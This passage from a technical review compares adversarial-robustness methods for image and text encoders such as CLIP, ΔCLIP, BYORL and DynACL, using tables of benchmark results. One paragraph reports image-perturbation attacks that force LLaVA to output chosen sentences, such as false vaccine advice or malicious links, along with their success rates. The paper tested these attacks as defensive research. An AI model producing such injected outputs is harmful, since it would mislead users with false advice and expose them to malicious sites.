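| Images | Text | Loss | Penalties | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Class names | Cross-entropy (TeCoA) | None | 32.2% |
| ImageNet | Class names | Contrastive | None | 31.2% |
| Web | Web captions | Contrastive | None | 34.9% |
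| ImageNet | Class names | Cross-entropy | Both | 33.9% |
| ImageNet | Machine-written captions | Contrastive | Both | 36.9% |
| Web | Web captions | Contrastive | Both | 37.7% |

The contrastive loss brought no gain on ImageNet class names. It may have been at a disadvantage there, because two images of the same class have identical text but still count as negatives for each other. With 1,000 classes and 256 images in a batch, about 22% of images have at least one such false negative.

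Real image–caption pairs added 3.7 points over class names with the same contrastive loss, but most of the improvement seems to come from the text rather than the photographs. With both penalties, replacing ImageNet's class names with captions from a vision-language model added 3.0 points, and switching to web images and captions added another 0.8. The web set was slightly smaller than ImageNet, so its advantage did not come from having more images.

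The amount of data also matters. With 100,000 web pairs instead of a million, the full method reached 31.8%, almost 6 points less. This is a reason to expect better results from training on billions of pairs. However, all these encoders remain weak at larger radii. At 4/255, four times the training radius, both versions of AdvFLYP scored about 4%.

Waseda and colleagues' method, QT-AFT, adds captions to FARE's loss, training the encoder to keep a perturbed image's features close to both the original image's features and those of a machine-written caption. On 16 datasets at 4/255, a ViT-B/16 reached 22.4% with FARE, 23.3% with FARE plus class names and 25.8% with FARE plus captions. All three models trained on the same ImageNet images, so the gain over class names most likely comes from the extra information in the captions.

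They then changed the captions to find out which words matter. Removing adjectives and adverbs lowered robust accuracy to 24.3%, which they take as evidence that describing colour, shape and size helps. But captions reduced to nouns alone, which also lack adjectives and adverbs, gave 25.6%, almost the same as full captions. Differences of about a point between these versions are therefore hard to interpret. The safest reading is that naming several things in an image is better than naming one.

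The average gain from captions disappeared in a larger network, ViT-L/14, where QT-AFT scored 24.7% across 12 datasets and FARE scored 25.5%. PCAM alone accounts for this reversal. It has only two classes, and FARE's 48.0% there is about what guessing would give, while QT-AFT scored 28.4%. On the other 11 datasets, QT-AFT led by an average of 0.8 points.

*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents DAFT, which uses both the original encoder's features and human-written captions from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, as targets. It pushes the perturbed image towards its own caption and away from the most similar other caption in the batch. At 2/255, average accuracy on 11 datasets was 37.7% with the original features alone, 33.7% with captions alone and 38.9% with both, so adding captions helped modestly,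 but they were a worse target on their own.

The paper also reports 26.5% for the original features combined with category labels, which would make labels harmful. That result is doubtful because its row matches the scores of PMG-AFT, a variant of TeCoA, on all three kinds of task in the paper, and may not come from the combination described. Waseda and colleagues found that adding class names to FARE helped slightly.

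### ΔCLIP: adversarial training from the start

Fine-tuning can only adjust an encoder that learned its features without attacks. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025; not the DAFT team) trained the image encoder on attacked images from the start. They trained their model, ΔCLIP, to minimize the CLIP loss while the attacker maximizes it, the same basic objective as AdvFLYP's. The data come from DataComp-1B, a public collection of more than a billion image–text pairs from the web.

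The text encoder first trains on clean data and then stays frozen, so the image encoder has fixed targets throughout adversarial training. Xing and colleagues later supported this choice by showing that fine-tuning the text encoder along with the image encoder lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 37.7% to 33.9%. Wang and colleagues also mixed the original web captions equally with machine-written ones and added a captioning loss, which had improved both standard and robust accuracy in early experiments.

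Training has three stages:

| Stage | Image size | Training samples | PGD steps | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 5.12 billion | 2 | 4/255 |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | 512 million | 3 | 4/255 |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 128 million | 4 | 8/255 |

This schedule makes the run feasible by doing 89% of the training on small images with an attack that needs little computation. The encoder, ViT-H/14, divides images into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so an image has 64 patches in the first stage and 576 in the last. Using the last stage's settings for all 5.76 billion samples would have required processing about nine times as many patches. Even with this schedule, training took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips, while AdvFLYP's fine-tuning ran on a single graphics card.

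Wang and colleagues tested all the encoders zero-shot against perturbations of up to 4/255, using two 100-step attacks from AutoAttack on 1,000 images per dataset. The TeCoA and FARE encoders are the ViT-L/14 versions trained at 4/255.

| Dataset | TeCoA, clean | TeCoA, attacked | FARE, clean | FARE, attacked | ΔCLIP, clean | ΔCLIP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.9% | 42.5% | 70.8% | 35.4% | 74.8% | 60.0% |
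| ObjectNet | 39.6% | 13.1% | 43.9% | 9.7% | 63.3% | 42.9% |
| Stanford Cars | 37.8% | 8.5% | 63.8% | 12.7% | 91.7% | 88.0% |
| Flowers | 38.4% | 12.4% | 58.0% | 12.2% | 77.0% | 66.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.4% | 29.7% | 76.3% | 27.2% | 95.1% | 68.0% |
| EuroSAT | 22.5% | 6.5% | 18.2% | 11.1% | 37.8% | 5.0% |

ΔCLIP's accuracy under attack on ImageNet was 17.5 points higher than TeCoA's, even though TeCoA had trained on ImageNet's labels. The lead was larger on most other datasets. On Stanford Cars, where the classes are makes and models of car, ΔCLIP had 88.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 12.7% for FARE. It also avoided most of the loss in standard accuracy that fine-tuning causes, scoring 74.8% on clean ImageNet images, compared with 75.5% for the original ViT-L/14.

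FARE and ΔCLIP clearly fail on EuroSAT. The dataset contains satellite images in ten classes, so an encoder that always gave the same answer would score roughly 10%, close to FARE's result. ΔCLIP scored 5.0%, and its standard accuracy was also low, at 37.8%, compared with 62.6% for the original CLIP. The classes may depend on fine textures and slight differences in colour, which a small perturbation can easily change. A lack of suitable web captions doesn't readily explain the low scores, because OpenCLIP, an ordinary model trained on public web pairs, scored 62.3% on clean EuroSAT images. Without its penalties, AdvFLYP also did poorly on EuroSAT, scoring 4.7% at 1/255, compared with 13.1% for TeCoA.

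### What could explain the lead

The comparison does not show that training from scratch is better by itself. ΔCLIP also has a larger network, a higher image resolution, far more adversarial training data and a larger final training radius than TeCoA and FARE, and it adds machine-written captions and a captioning loss. Wang and colleagues did not vary these one at a time, but other experiments give some idea of their importance.

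Network size alone probably explains little. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) applied FARE to larger CLIP models, using perturbations of 2/255 for both training and attacks. ImageNet robust accuracy was 47.6% for ViT-L/14 and 48.4% for ViT-H/14, the architecture ΔCLIP uses. The even larger ViT-g/14 reached only 41.8%, perhaps because it was trained with smaller batches. Size might still matter more when a network trains on billions of attacked images, as ΔCLIP did.

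Higher image resolution could increase or decrease robustness. A 336-by-336 image shows more detail than a 224-by-224 one, but it also gives the attacker 2.25 times as many pixel values to change.

The training radius may have helped. Wang and colleagues found that raising it from 2/255 to 4/255 improved ImageNet accuracy at a test radius of 4/255 from 35.7% to 42.5% for TeCoA and from 17.4% to 35.4% for FARE. Training beyond the test radius, as ΔCLIP did in its last stage, may help less. When Khodabandeh and colleagues trained DINOv2 with FARE's loss, raising the radius from 4/255 to 8/255 barely changed accuracy at 4/255.

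The most plausible remaining main cause is the quantity and variety of the data. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, while ΔCLIP processed 5.76 billion samples with much more varied text. AdvFLYP also improved with ten times as much data, which supports this explanation. But a long adversarial fine-tuning run on DataComp-1B, starting from an ordinary ViT-H/14, might do as well as training from scratch. Wang and colleagues did not test this.

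### Vision-language models built on robust encoders

LLaVA is a vision-language model that passes CLIP's image features to a language model, which describes the image or answers questions about it. Wang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with ΔCLIP as its image encoder and attacked the complete model. In the table, the COCO columns give CIDEr scores, which measure how closely generated captions match human ones. The VQAv2 columns give accuracy on questions about images.

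| Image encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | COCO, 8/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 | VQAv2, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 94.0 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 61.8% | 31.3% | 22.4% |
| FARE | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| ΔCLIP with adversarial instruction tuning | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

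With ΔCLIP, LLaVA was almost twice as robust at 4/255 as with FARE, and its clean results were close to those with the original encoder. The clean comparison favours ΔCLIP because the original encoder used smaller images. In another test at equal resolution, the original scored 76.6% on clean VQAv2 questions and ΔCLIP scored 75.9%.

A robust encoder can also affect how often a model describes objects that are not in the image. On POPE, a benchmark for this kind of error, LLaVA scored 85.9 with the original encoder, 84.8 with ΔCLIP, 77.8 with FARE and 75.0 with TeCoA. Part of the apparent robustness of a fine-tuned encoder may thus come from the model relying less on the image, whether or not the image has been attacked.

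The last row of the table adds adversarial instruction tuning. The attacker perturbs the image to make LLaVA predict the wrong next word of an answer, and training teaches LLaVA to predict the right one. Training at 8/255 gained 11.3 points on VQAv2 at that radius but lost 5.3 on clean images. The same procedure failed completely with an ordinary CLIP encoder, which suggests that it needs an already robust encoder.

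Wang and colleagues also tried to force LLaVA to produce an exact sentence, such as false advice about vaccines or a link to a malicious website. They used six target sentences with ten images each. At a radius of 4/255, the attack always succeeded with the original CLIP and never with any of the robust encoders. At 16/255, it succeeded in 65.0% of cases with FARE, 26.7% with TeCoA and 3.3% with ΔCLIP after instruction tuning at 8/255. Without this tuning, ΔCLIP was much weaker at 16/255 despite resisting every attack at 4/255, and for one sentence the attack worked on nine of the ten images.

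The newer fine-tuning methods bring much smaller gains in LLaVA than ΔCLIP does. At 2/255, DAFT raised the average caption score from FARE's 39.2 to 41.5 and average accuracy on four question-answering datasets from 29.0% to 30.1%. At 4/255, CARE improved VQAv2 accuracy from 30.5% to 34.8% but only matched FARE on captions. However, both can replace the encoder in an existing LLaVA model. ΔCLIP learned its features from scratch, so Wang and colleagues had to train LLaVA to use them.

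### Attacks on the text encoder

All the attacks so far change only the image. Abad Rocamora and colleagues studied attacks on CLIP's text encoder, which matters when people use CLIP to search for images, filter data or guide an image generator. Their method, LEAF, applies FARE's idea to text:

$$\min_g\ \mathbb{E}_t\left[\max_{d(t,t')\le k}\|g(t')-g_0(t)\|_2^2\right]$$

Here *g*₀ is the original text encoder and *d* is the Levenshtein distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn *t* into *t*′. LEAF trains with *k* = 1.

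PGD changes its input in small steps, which text doesn't allow, so the attack searches in two rounds. It first tries inserting a space at 50 random positions and keeps the position that moves the features most. It then tries 50 random characters at that position and keeps the one that moves the features most. The attack takes 3.2 seconds for 128 sentences, compared with 15 to 118 seconds for versions of Charmer, an earlier and more thorough attack.

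Changing a single character can change a word's meaning, as when "cat" becomes "car", and an encoder that ignores such changes would fail to distinguish the two words. LEAF therefore rejects changes that create a new English word. Without this rule, standard accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.7% before text training to 65.5%.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues combined LEAF with a FARE image encoder and tested the pair on images and on AG-News, a set of news articles sorted by topic. For ViT-L/14, accuracy on the articles after a one-character attack rose from 44.5% to 63.2%, while ImageNet accuracy under an image attack at 2/255 fell from 47.6% to 46.0%. When two-character attacks altered the search phrases used to find images, the robust pair ranked the correct image first for 40.2% of searches, compared with 30.7% for the original CLIP.

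Training on random character changes raised accuracy on the articles by 9.9 points, about half of the 18.7-point gain from LEAF's full search. With images, training on random noise barely helps against an attack. Random changes probably help more with text because a single character offers far fewer possible changes than thousands of pixel values, so they cover more of what an attacker could do. Each encoder was trained separately, and the paper does not test an attacker who changes the image and the text together.

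### Are captions labels?

ΔCLIP and AdvFLYP count as label-free because nobody sorts their training images into a fixed list of categories, and the captions already exist on the web.

But a caption often contains the word that a zero-shot classifier will later need. When a caption gives a car's make and model, matching it to the photograph is close to supervised classification with an unlimited list of classes. This may help explain ΔCLIP's result on Stanford Cars. Public web data appear to be rich in such captions, since OpenCLIP, which also learned from public web data, scored 89.6% on clean car images, compared with 77.9% for OpenAI's model.

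Machine-written captions make self-supervision even harder to distinguish from language supervision. A developer can generate them for any unlabeled image, but the captioning model learned to describe images from text that other people wrote. FARE uses no text during fine-tuning, but it still receives language supervision indirectly, because its targets come from a teacher encoder that learned from 400 million captions.

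Robust CLIP encoders are thus good evidence that adversarial pretraining can work without a fixed set of labels, but weaker evidence about what a network can learn from images alone. None of these papers reports a direct test, which would train the same network on the DataComp-1B images once with their captions and once with an image-only adversarial loss.

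## Label-free against supervised adversarial training

Several papers report that label-free adversarial pretraining matches or exceeds supervised adversarial training. Kim and colleagues called RoCL comparable, Luo and colleagues reported the first label-free result above a supervised baseline, and Addepalli and colleagues reported higher scores than TRADES on a large network. A fair test needs the same network, training images, attack and evaluation protocol for both methods, and an equally well-tuned supervised baseline. Small changes to the baseline are enough to reverse the result.

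### Frozen encoders

The table gives results for frozen encoders with standard linear probing, at a radius of 8/255. Addepalli and colleagues measured TRADES, DeACL and ProFeAT, as well as every method on the larger network. The other figures come from Luo and colleagues. The AdvCL encoder is the version that doesn't use ImageNet.

| Network | Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
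|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Supervised, PGD | 84.35% | 46.23% | 58.98% | 23.27% |
| ResNet-18 | Supervised, TRADES | 83.74% | 47.60% | 59.07% | 23.14% |
| ResNet-18 | RoCL | 77.90% | 26.12% | 42.93% | 8.72% |
| ResNet-18 | ACL | 79.32% | 37.62% | 45.34% | 15.68% |
| ResNet-18 | AdvCL | 73.23% | 37.46% | 37.58% | 15.45% |
| ResNet-18 | DynACL | 77.41% | 45.04% | 45.73% | 19.25% |
| ResNet-18 | DynACL++ | 79.81% | 46.46% | 52.26% | 20.05% |
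| ResNet-18 | DeACL | 80.05% | 48.15% | 51.53% | 21.91% |
| ResNet-18 | ProFeAT | 81.68% | 47.02% | 53.47% | 22.61% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Supervised, TRADES | 85.50% | 51.59% | 59.87% | 25.72% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | DynACL++ | 80.97% | 45.50% | 52.60% | 20.58% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | DeACL | 83.83% | 48.85% | 52.92% | 23.82% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | ProFeAT | 87.62% | 51.95% | 61.08% | 26.81% |

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, DynACL++ is 0.23 points more robust than plain supervised training, but its standard accuracy is 4.5 points lower. On CIFAR-100, it trails by 3.2 points under attack and 6.7 points on clean images. On CIFAR-10, DynACL++ also gains nothing from the larger network, while TRADES gains 4 points and ProFeAT almost 5.

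Among label-free methods, ProFeAT has the strongest claim to matching supervised adversarial training. On WideResNet-34-10, it beats TRADES on both datasets, with and without an attack. Its lead under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 is only 0.36 points, and ProFeAT's results had a standard deviation of 0.19 points over three runs, so this result is close to a tie. The 1.1-point lead on CIFAR-100 is harder to attribute to chance. ProFeAT's student also trains on strongly augmented images, and a fuller comparison would check how much TRADES gains from the same augmentation.

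3SAT's frozen encoder scored higher under AutoAttack than every ResNet-18 in the table, including the supervised ones, but its results still need independent confirmation.

The largest label-free lead is on STL-10, where Luo and colleagues measured 47.2% accuracy under AutoAttack for DynACL++ and 29.2% for supervised training. STL-10 has 5,000 labeled training images and 100,000 unlabeled ones, and plain supervised training can use only the labeled images. The lead therefore probably comes from the extra images. Being able to use them is a real advantage of label-free training, but it doesn't show that label-free training learns equally well from the same images.

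### Different papers, different baselines

Fan and colleagues measured 42.2% accuracy under AutoAttack for a supervised ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with standard linear probing. Luo and colleagues obtained 46.2% in the same evaluation, and Addepalli and colleagues obtained 47.6%. Addepalli and colleagues' network used TRADES, which explains some of the spread, while Luo and colleagues took carefully tuned settings from earlier work. The original AdvCL reached 42.6%, about the same as Fan and colleagues' baseline and 5 points below Addepalli and colleagues'.

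Results for label-free methods also vary between papers. Addepalli and colleagues list RoCL at 23.4% and ACL at 39.1%, while Luo and colleagues report 26.1% and 37.6%. DeACL rose from its published 45.3% to 48.2% when Addepalli and colleagues trained it with their own SimCLR teacher. With that teacher, DeACL is slightly more robust than TRADES on the small network, but its standard accuracy is 3.7 points lower. Addepalli and colleagues also list AdvCL at 42.6%, but their table leaves out that its pseudo-labels came from an ImageNet encoder.

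For the larger network, too, which method scores higher depends on which TRADES result is used. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, tested the TRADES network that its developers had released and measured 52.6% under MultiTargeted, a strong attack that aims at each wrong class in turn. ProFeAT's 51.95% is below that figure but above the 51.59% that Addepalli and colleagues measured for their own TRADES network. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the attacks differ and the released network kept its original classifier.

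### The strongest supervised networks

Plain PGD training and TRADES date from 2017 and 2019, and supervised training has improved a lot since. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. CodeSOTA, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists 71.1% for the best of three RobustBench entries on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. That entry is a WideResNet-70-16, much larger than any network in the table above, and its training set included millions of generated images.

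Network size explains only part of the difference. An older copy of the leaderboard in *Initial Query* includes supervised networks about the same size as the label-free ones. A PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18, reached 58.5% with 100 million generated images, and a WideResNet-34-10 reached 60.3% with 10 million. The best label-free results in the table are about 10 points lower on the small network and 8 points lower on the large one.

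Label-free training therefore matches supervised training only when both use the original 50,000 images and the supervised method uses an older recipe. The leaderboard does not show that labels cause the remaining gap, because label-free methods could also train on generated images, which none of the comparisons above tested.

### Differences shrink after full fine-tuning

Luo and colleagues evaluated the same ResNet-18 encoders with all three protocols. These are their CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack:

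| Pretraining | Standard linear probing | Adversarial linear probing | Adversarial full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, PGD | 46.23% | 47.00% | 48.96% |
| RoCL | 26.12% | 29.69% | 45.02% |
| ACL | 37.62% | 40.91% | 49.46% |
| AdvCL | 37.46% | 37.28% | 48.58% |
| DynACL | 45.04% | 45.72% | 50.54% |
| DynACL++ | 46.46% | 47.95% | 50.31% |

The label-free methods differ by up to 20 points when the encoder is frozen and by less than 6 after full fine-tuning. RoCL gains 19 points with fine-tuning, and this gain must come mostly from the labels. It still ends below the supervised network, while DynACL ends 1.6 points above that network. DynACL++ is better than DynACL before fine-tuning and slightly worse afterwards, so its pseudo-label stage adds nothing once real labels are available.

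A developer who has all the labels and enough compute for adversarial training can therefore expect a gain of one or two points from label-free pretraining. The case for it is stronger when labels are scarce.

### Pseudo-labels and why they fail

Uesato and colleagues proposed two ways to use unlabeled images in adversarial training. One applies a smoothness term like that of TRADES. The other trains an ordinary classifier on the labeled images, uses it to give the rest pseudo-labels *ŷ*, and then runs adversarial training on those. UAT++ adds both to the supervised loss:

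$$\mathcal{L}=L_{\mathrm{sup}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\delta}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)+\max_{\delta'}L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(\hat{y}(x),\,p(x+\delta')\big)\Big]$$

Here *p*(*x*) is the network's predicted probabilities and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ.

With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels and 32,000 unlabeled images, UAT++ reached 54.1% robust accuracy. Supervised training reached 32.5% with the 4,000 labels alone and 55.5% with true labels for all the images. All three networks were tested with the same 20-step gradient attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack.

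Pseudo-labels can help even when many of them are wrong. Uesato and colleagues trained networks with only the pseudo-label loss, leaving out the smoothness term, and varied the quality of the first classifier. Robust accuracy hardly changed until about 23% of the pseudo-labels were wrong. With 48% wrong, it was still 6.3 points higher than without the unlabeled images. They suggest that the unlabeled images mainly teach the network to classify an image and its attacked copies the same way, which it can learn even when the label is wrong.

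This tolerance has a limit. Jiang and colleagues ran UAT++ with 1% of the CIFAR-10 labels (500 images), and only 37.7% of its pseudo-labels were correct. This error rate was higher than any Uesato and colleagues had tested, and their noise experiment had also kept 4,000 true labels. A network that learns such pseudo-labels well will repeat their mistakes. Robust accuracy fell to 30.5%, from 50.4% with 10% of the labels, and standard accuracy was only 41.9%.

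Uesato and colleagues proved that one labeled example and roughly √*d* unlabeled ones can train a robust classifier in the two-cluster model of Schmidt and colleagues. The proof works because one labeled example already gives a fairly accurate classifier in that model, but 500 labeled examples are not enough to do this for photographs.

### Pretraining with 1% of the labels

Self-supervised pretraining helps by improving the pseudo-labels. Jiang and colleagues pretrained an encoder with ACL on all the images, then trained it on the few labeled ones to produce pseudo-labels. They then returned to the pretrained weights and ran adversarial training on all the images. With 500 labels, 86.7% of the pseudo-labels were correct.

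Luo and colleagues followed the same procedure with DynACL++, and repeated the ACL experiment under AutoAttack:

| Method | Labels | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAT++ | 10% | 70.8% | 50.4% | – |
| ACL | 10% | 75.1% | 50.0% | 45.5% |
| DynACL++ | 10% | 78.3% | 53.0% | 48.6% |
| UAT++ | 1% | 41.9% | 30.5% | – |
| ACL | 1% | 74.8% | 50.5% | 45.7% |
| DynACL++ | 1% | 76.8% | 51.3% | 47.0% |

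With 500 labels, DynACL++ was only 2 points less robust than the fully fine-tuned supervised network, which used 50,000. ACL did no better with 10% of the labels than with 1%, so the number of labels did not limit its performance.

Other ways of improving the pseudo-labels may also work. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Low-Label Regime via Adaptively Weighted Regularization*, Yang, Kong and Kim (2023) used a teacher trained with ordinary semi-supervised learning, and their method doesn't need a robust encoder to start from. With 8% of the CIFAR-10 labels, they report standard and robust accuracy comparable to supervised adversarial training with all the labels.

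### BYORL

Gowal, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Robustness for the Low-Label, High-Data Regime*, avoided pseudo-labels altogether. Their method, BYORL (bootstrap your own robust latents), adds an attack to BYOL and then trains a linear classifier on the frozen encoder with whatever labels are available. For two views *v* and *v*′ of an image, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(v,v')=2-2\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{sim}\big(q_\theta(v+\delta),\,z_\xi(v')\big)$$

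where *q*_θ is the online network's prediction and *z*_ξ is the target network's output. Each training step works as follows:

1. Pass the clean view *v*′ through the target network.
2. Run 40 PGD steps on *v* to make the online network's prediction as different as possible from the target's output.
3. Swap the two views, repeat the attack and add the two losses.
4. Update the online weights to reduce the total, then move the target weights slightly towards them.

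Gowal and colleagues found that attacking the target network's view instead made training less stable, because the online network saw only clean images and its normalization statistics did not fit attacked ones. They also found that additionally training the online network to match its own outputs for clean and attacked images increased the risk of collapse. 3SAT's developers later found the same with a similar loss.

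BYORL also needs a strong attack during training. With five PGD steps, the encoder had 85.3% standard accuracy but only 1.1% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy rose to 37.9% with 10 steps, 42.6% with 20 and 43.4% with 40. ACL and DynACL train with five steps and do not fail in this way, so BYORL's longer attack uses up part of the time it saves by not needing large batches of negatives.

The best-known results use a different threat, an ℓ2 radius of 128/255, which Gowal and colleagues describe as easier to resist than the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. With 500 labels and no data beyond CIFAR-10, BYORL reached 65.4% robust accuracy, compared with 69.2% for an earlier supervised network that had all the labels. Adding 500,000 unlabeled web images raised BYORL's accuracy to 75.5%, above the best published result at the time, 72.9%. With those images and all the labels, it reached 77.6%.

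Against ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, BYORL was up to twice as accurate as pseudo-labeling when labels were scarce, but a few points less accurate when all labels were available. Using more than 5% of the labels didn't raise its robust accuracy, which makes sense because the labels train only a linear classifier. With all the labels but no extra images, its robust accuracy was between 41% and 44% for every network size, lower than DynACL++ later reached with a smaller network.

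The web images raised that figure to 52.8%, so label-free pretraining benefits from more data. Carmon and colleagues had collected the same images for supervised training with pseudo-labels, and *Initial Query* lists their network at 59.5% under AutoAttack. The two networks have different designs, and the attacks are similar but not identical. Still, a gap of almost 7 points with the same extra images suggests that labels, or pseudo-labels from a good classifier, help when they are plentiful.

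Gowal and colleagues also trained BYORL on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 four times the usual width. Against perturbations of 4/255, with a frozen encoder and an adversarially trained linear classifier, it reached 45.4% robust accuracy with all the labels, 41.6% with 10% and 31.6% with 1%. They cite 39.7% for plain supervised adversarial training, under a weaker attack, and 47.0% for the best supervised result at the time. With 1% of the labels, BYORL's accuracy under attack was higher than the 25.4% they cite for ordinary supervised training on clean images.

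### Transfer to other datasets

An encoder that works on several datasets can justify a long pretraining run. Addepalli and colleagues pretrained on CIFAR-10, froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier on clean STL-10 images:

| Pretraining | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet-34-10, clean | WideResNet-34-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, TRADES | 54.7% | 22.3% | 67.2% | 30.5% |
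| DeACL | 60.1% | 30.7% | 66.5% | 28.4% |
| ProFeAT | 64.3% | 31.0% | 69.9% | 31.7% |

ProFeAT's accuracy under attack was almost 9 points higher than that of TRADES on the small network but only about 1 point higher on the large one. DeACL nearly matched ProFeAT on the small network and scored below TRADES on the large one. STL-10 is an easy test of transfer, because nine of its ten classes also occur in CIFAR-10.

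Robustness is harder to transfer from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 than to STL-10. Under attacks of size 8/255, a linear classifier on BYORL's features scored 14.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 7.2% for one on a supervised network's features. On STL-10, the two were within a point of each other. A likely reason is that training on ten class labels leads a network to ignore details that don't separate those classes, which would matter little on STL-10 but more on CIFAR-100, where the classes are finer. Both CIFAR-100 scores are well below the 23% that a supervised ResNet-18 reaches when trained on CIFAR-100 itself.

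Full fine-tuning gives a similar pattern. On Caltech-101, a dataset with about 100 kinds of object and at most 30 training images of each, ProFeAT scored 42.1% and TRADES 39.4% after pretraining on CIFAR-10. After pretraining on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, they scored 41.3% and 41.0%. A supervised encoder thus transfers about as well as a label-free one if its labels are varied enough.

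### Training cost

Addepalli and colleagues count 1,210 forward and backward passes for TRADES, 1,800 for ProFeAT, 6,000 for RoCL, 12,000 each for ACL and DynACL, and 13,000 for AdvCL. The older contrastive methods therefore need about five to ten times as many passes as supervised training with TRADES.

The estimate for ProFeAT may be too low. The 12,000 passes for ACL seem to include both views of each image, while the 1,000 for ProFeAT's SimCLR teacher seem to include only one pass per pair of views. Counting both views would bring ProFeAT to about 2,800 passes, or 2.3 times as many as TRADES. Developers can avoid most of these passes by starting from an already trained teacher.

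ProFeAT also loses less robustness than TRADES when training uses fewer attack steps. When Addepalli and colleagues reduced the number of steps from five to two on CIFAR-100, ProFeAT's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 26.9% to 26.2%, while that of TRADES fell from 25.8% to 24.0%.

### Coreset selection and ImageNet

The estimate of 650 hours for ACL on ImageNet assumes four graphics cards and images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Xu and colleagues never made that run. Their alternative, robustness-aware coreset selection, trains on a small subset *S* of the training images *X*, chosen to solve

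$$\min_{S\subseteq X,\ |S|\le k|X|}\ L_{\mathrm{RD}}\Big(U;\ \arg\min_\theta L_{\mathrm{ACL}}(S;\theta)\Big)$$

where *k* is the fraction of images to keep and *U* is a small unlabeled validation set. *L*_RD, the representational divergence, measures how far an attack moves the network's outputs for the images in *U*.

Training a network on every possible subset is impossible, so Xu and colleagues replace the full training run with a single gradient step and choose whole batches one at a time:

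1. Compute the gradient of the ACL loss for every batch.
2. Compute the gradient of the divergence on the validation set.
3. Add the batch whose gradient points most nearly in the same direction, weighted by its size, so that training on it should also reduce the divergence.
4. Take a step with that batch on a temporary copy of the weights, and return to step 2 until the subset is full.

To save time, the greedy subset search uses only the gradients of the projection head and a shorter attack. On CIFAR, training uses all the images for the first 100 epochs, then a subset that is reselected every 20 epochs. A theorem bounds how much worse the selected subset can be than the best one, but the bound loosens as more images are selected, so the experiments are better evidence that the method works.

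They pretrained a WideResNet-28-10 on the shrunken ImageNet images and tested it on CIFAR-10:

| Pretraining | Hours | Frozen, clean | Frozen, AutoAttack | Fully fine-tuned, clean | Fully fine-tuned, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, no attack | 147.4 | 84.4% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 49.7% |
| ACL, random subset | 94.3 | 68.8% | 15.9% | 84.8% | 50.1% |
| ACL, selected subset | 111.8 | 70.0% | 22.5% | 85.2% | 52.2% |

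Coreset selection took 17.5 hours longer than choosing images at random and raised the frozen encoder's robust accuracy by 6.6 points. It was faster than ordinary contrastive learning on the full dataset. Replacing ACL's attack with a single gradient step did not produce robust features and took longer than coreset selection.

The frozen encoder's 22.5% is well below the 37.6% that a smaller network reached when pretrained with ACL on CIFAR-10 itself. ImageNet's wider range of objects did not make up for the change of dataset and the reduced training. After full fine-tuning, ACL on the selected subset beat contrastive pretraining without attacks by 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 points on CIFAR-100. These tests use CIFAR, so they measure how well ImageNet pretraining transfers, whereas the BYORL experiments measure robustness on ImageNet itself.

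## Theory of adversarial contrastive learning

Experiments can test an encoder on only a few tasks, but people who publish a robust encoder want a guarantee for tasks not yet chosen. Several papers prove such guarantees under simplifying assumptions. The guarantees are too weak at realistic sizes to predict accuracy, but the proofs help explain when robustness can carry over to new tasks.

### What unlabeled data can replace

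Carmon and colleagues studied the two-cluster model that Schmidt and colleagues had introduced. Each label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example is *x* = *y*μ plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each of *d* coordinates. They set ‖μ‖² = *d* and σ² = √(*dn*₀), so that *n*₀ labeled examples are enough to classify at least two thirds of ordinary test examples correctly. Resisting ℓ∞ perturbations of size ε takes roughly

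$$n_0\cdot\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$$

examples. With *n*₀ = 100, *d* = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.5, this is 100 × 0.25 × 100, or about 2,500, ignoring constants. (The theorems require ε to be just below 0.5.)

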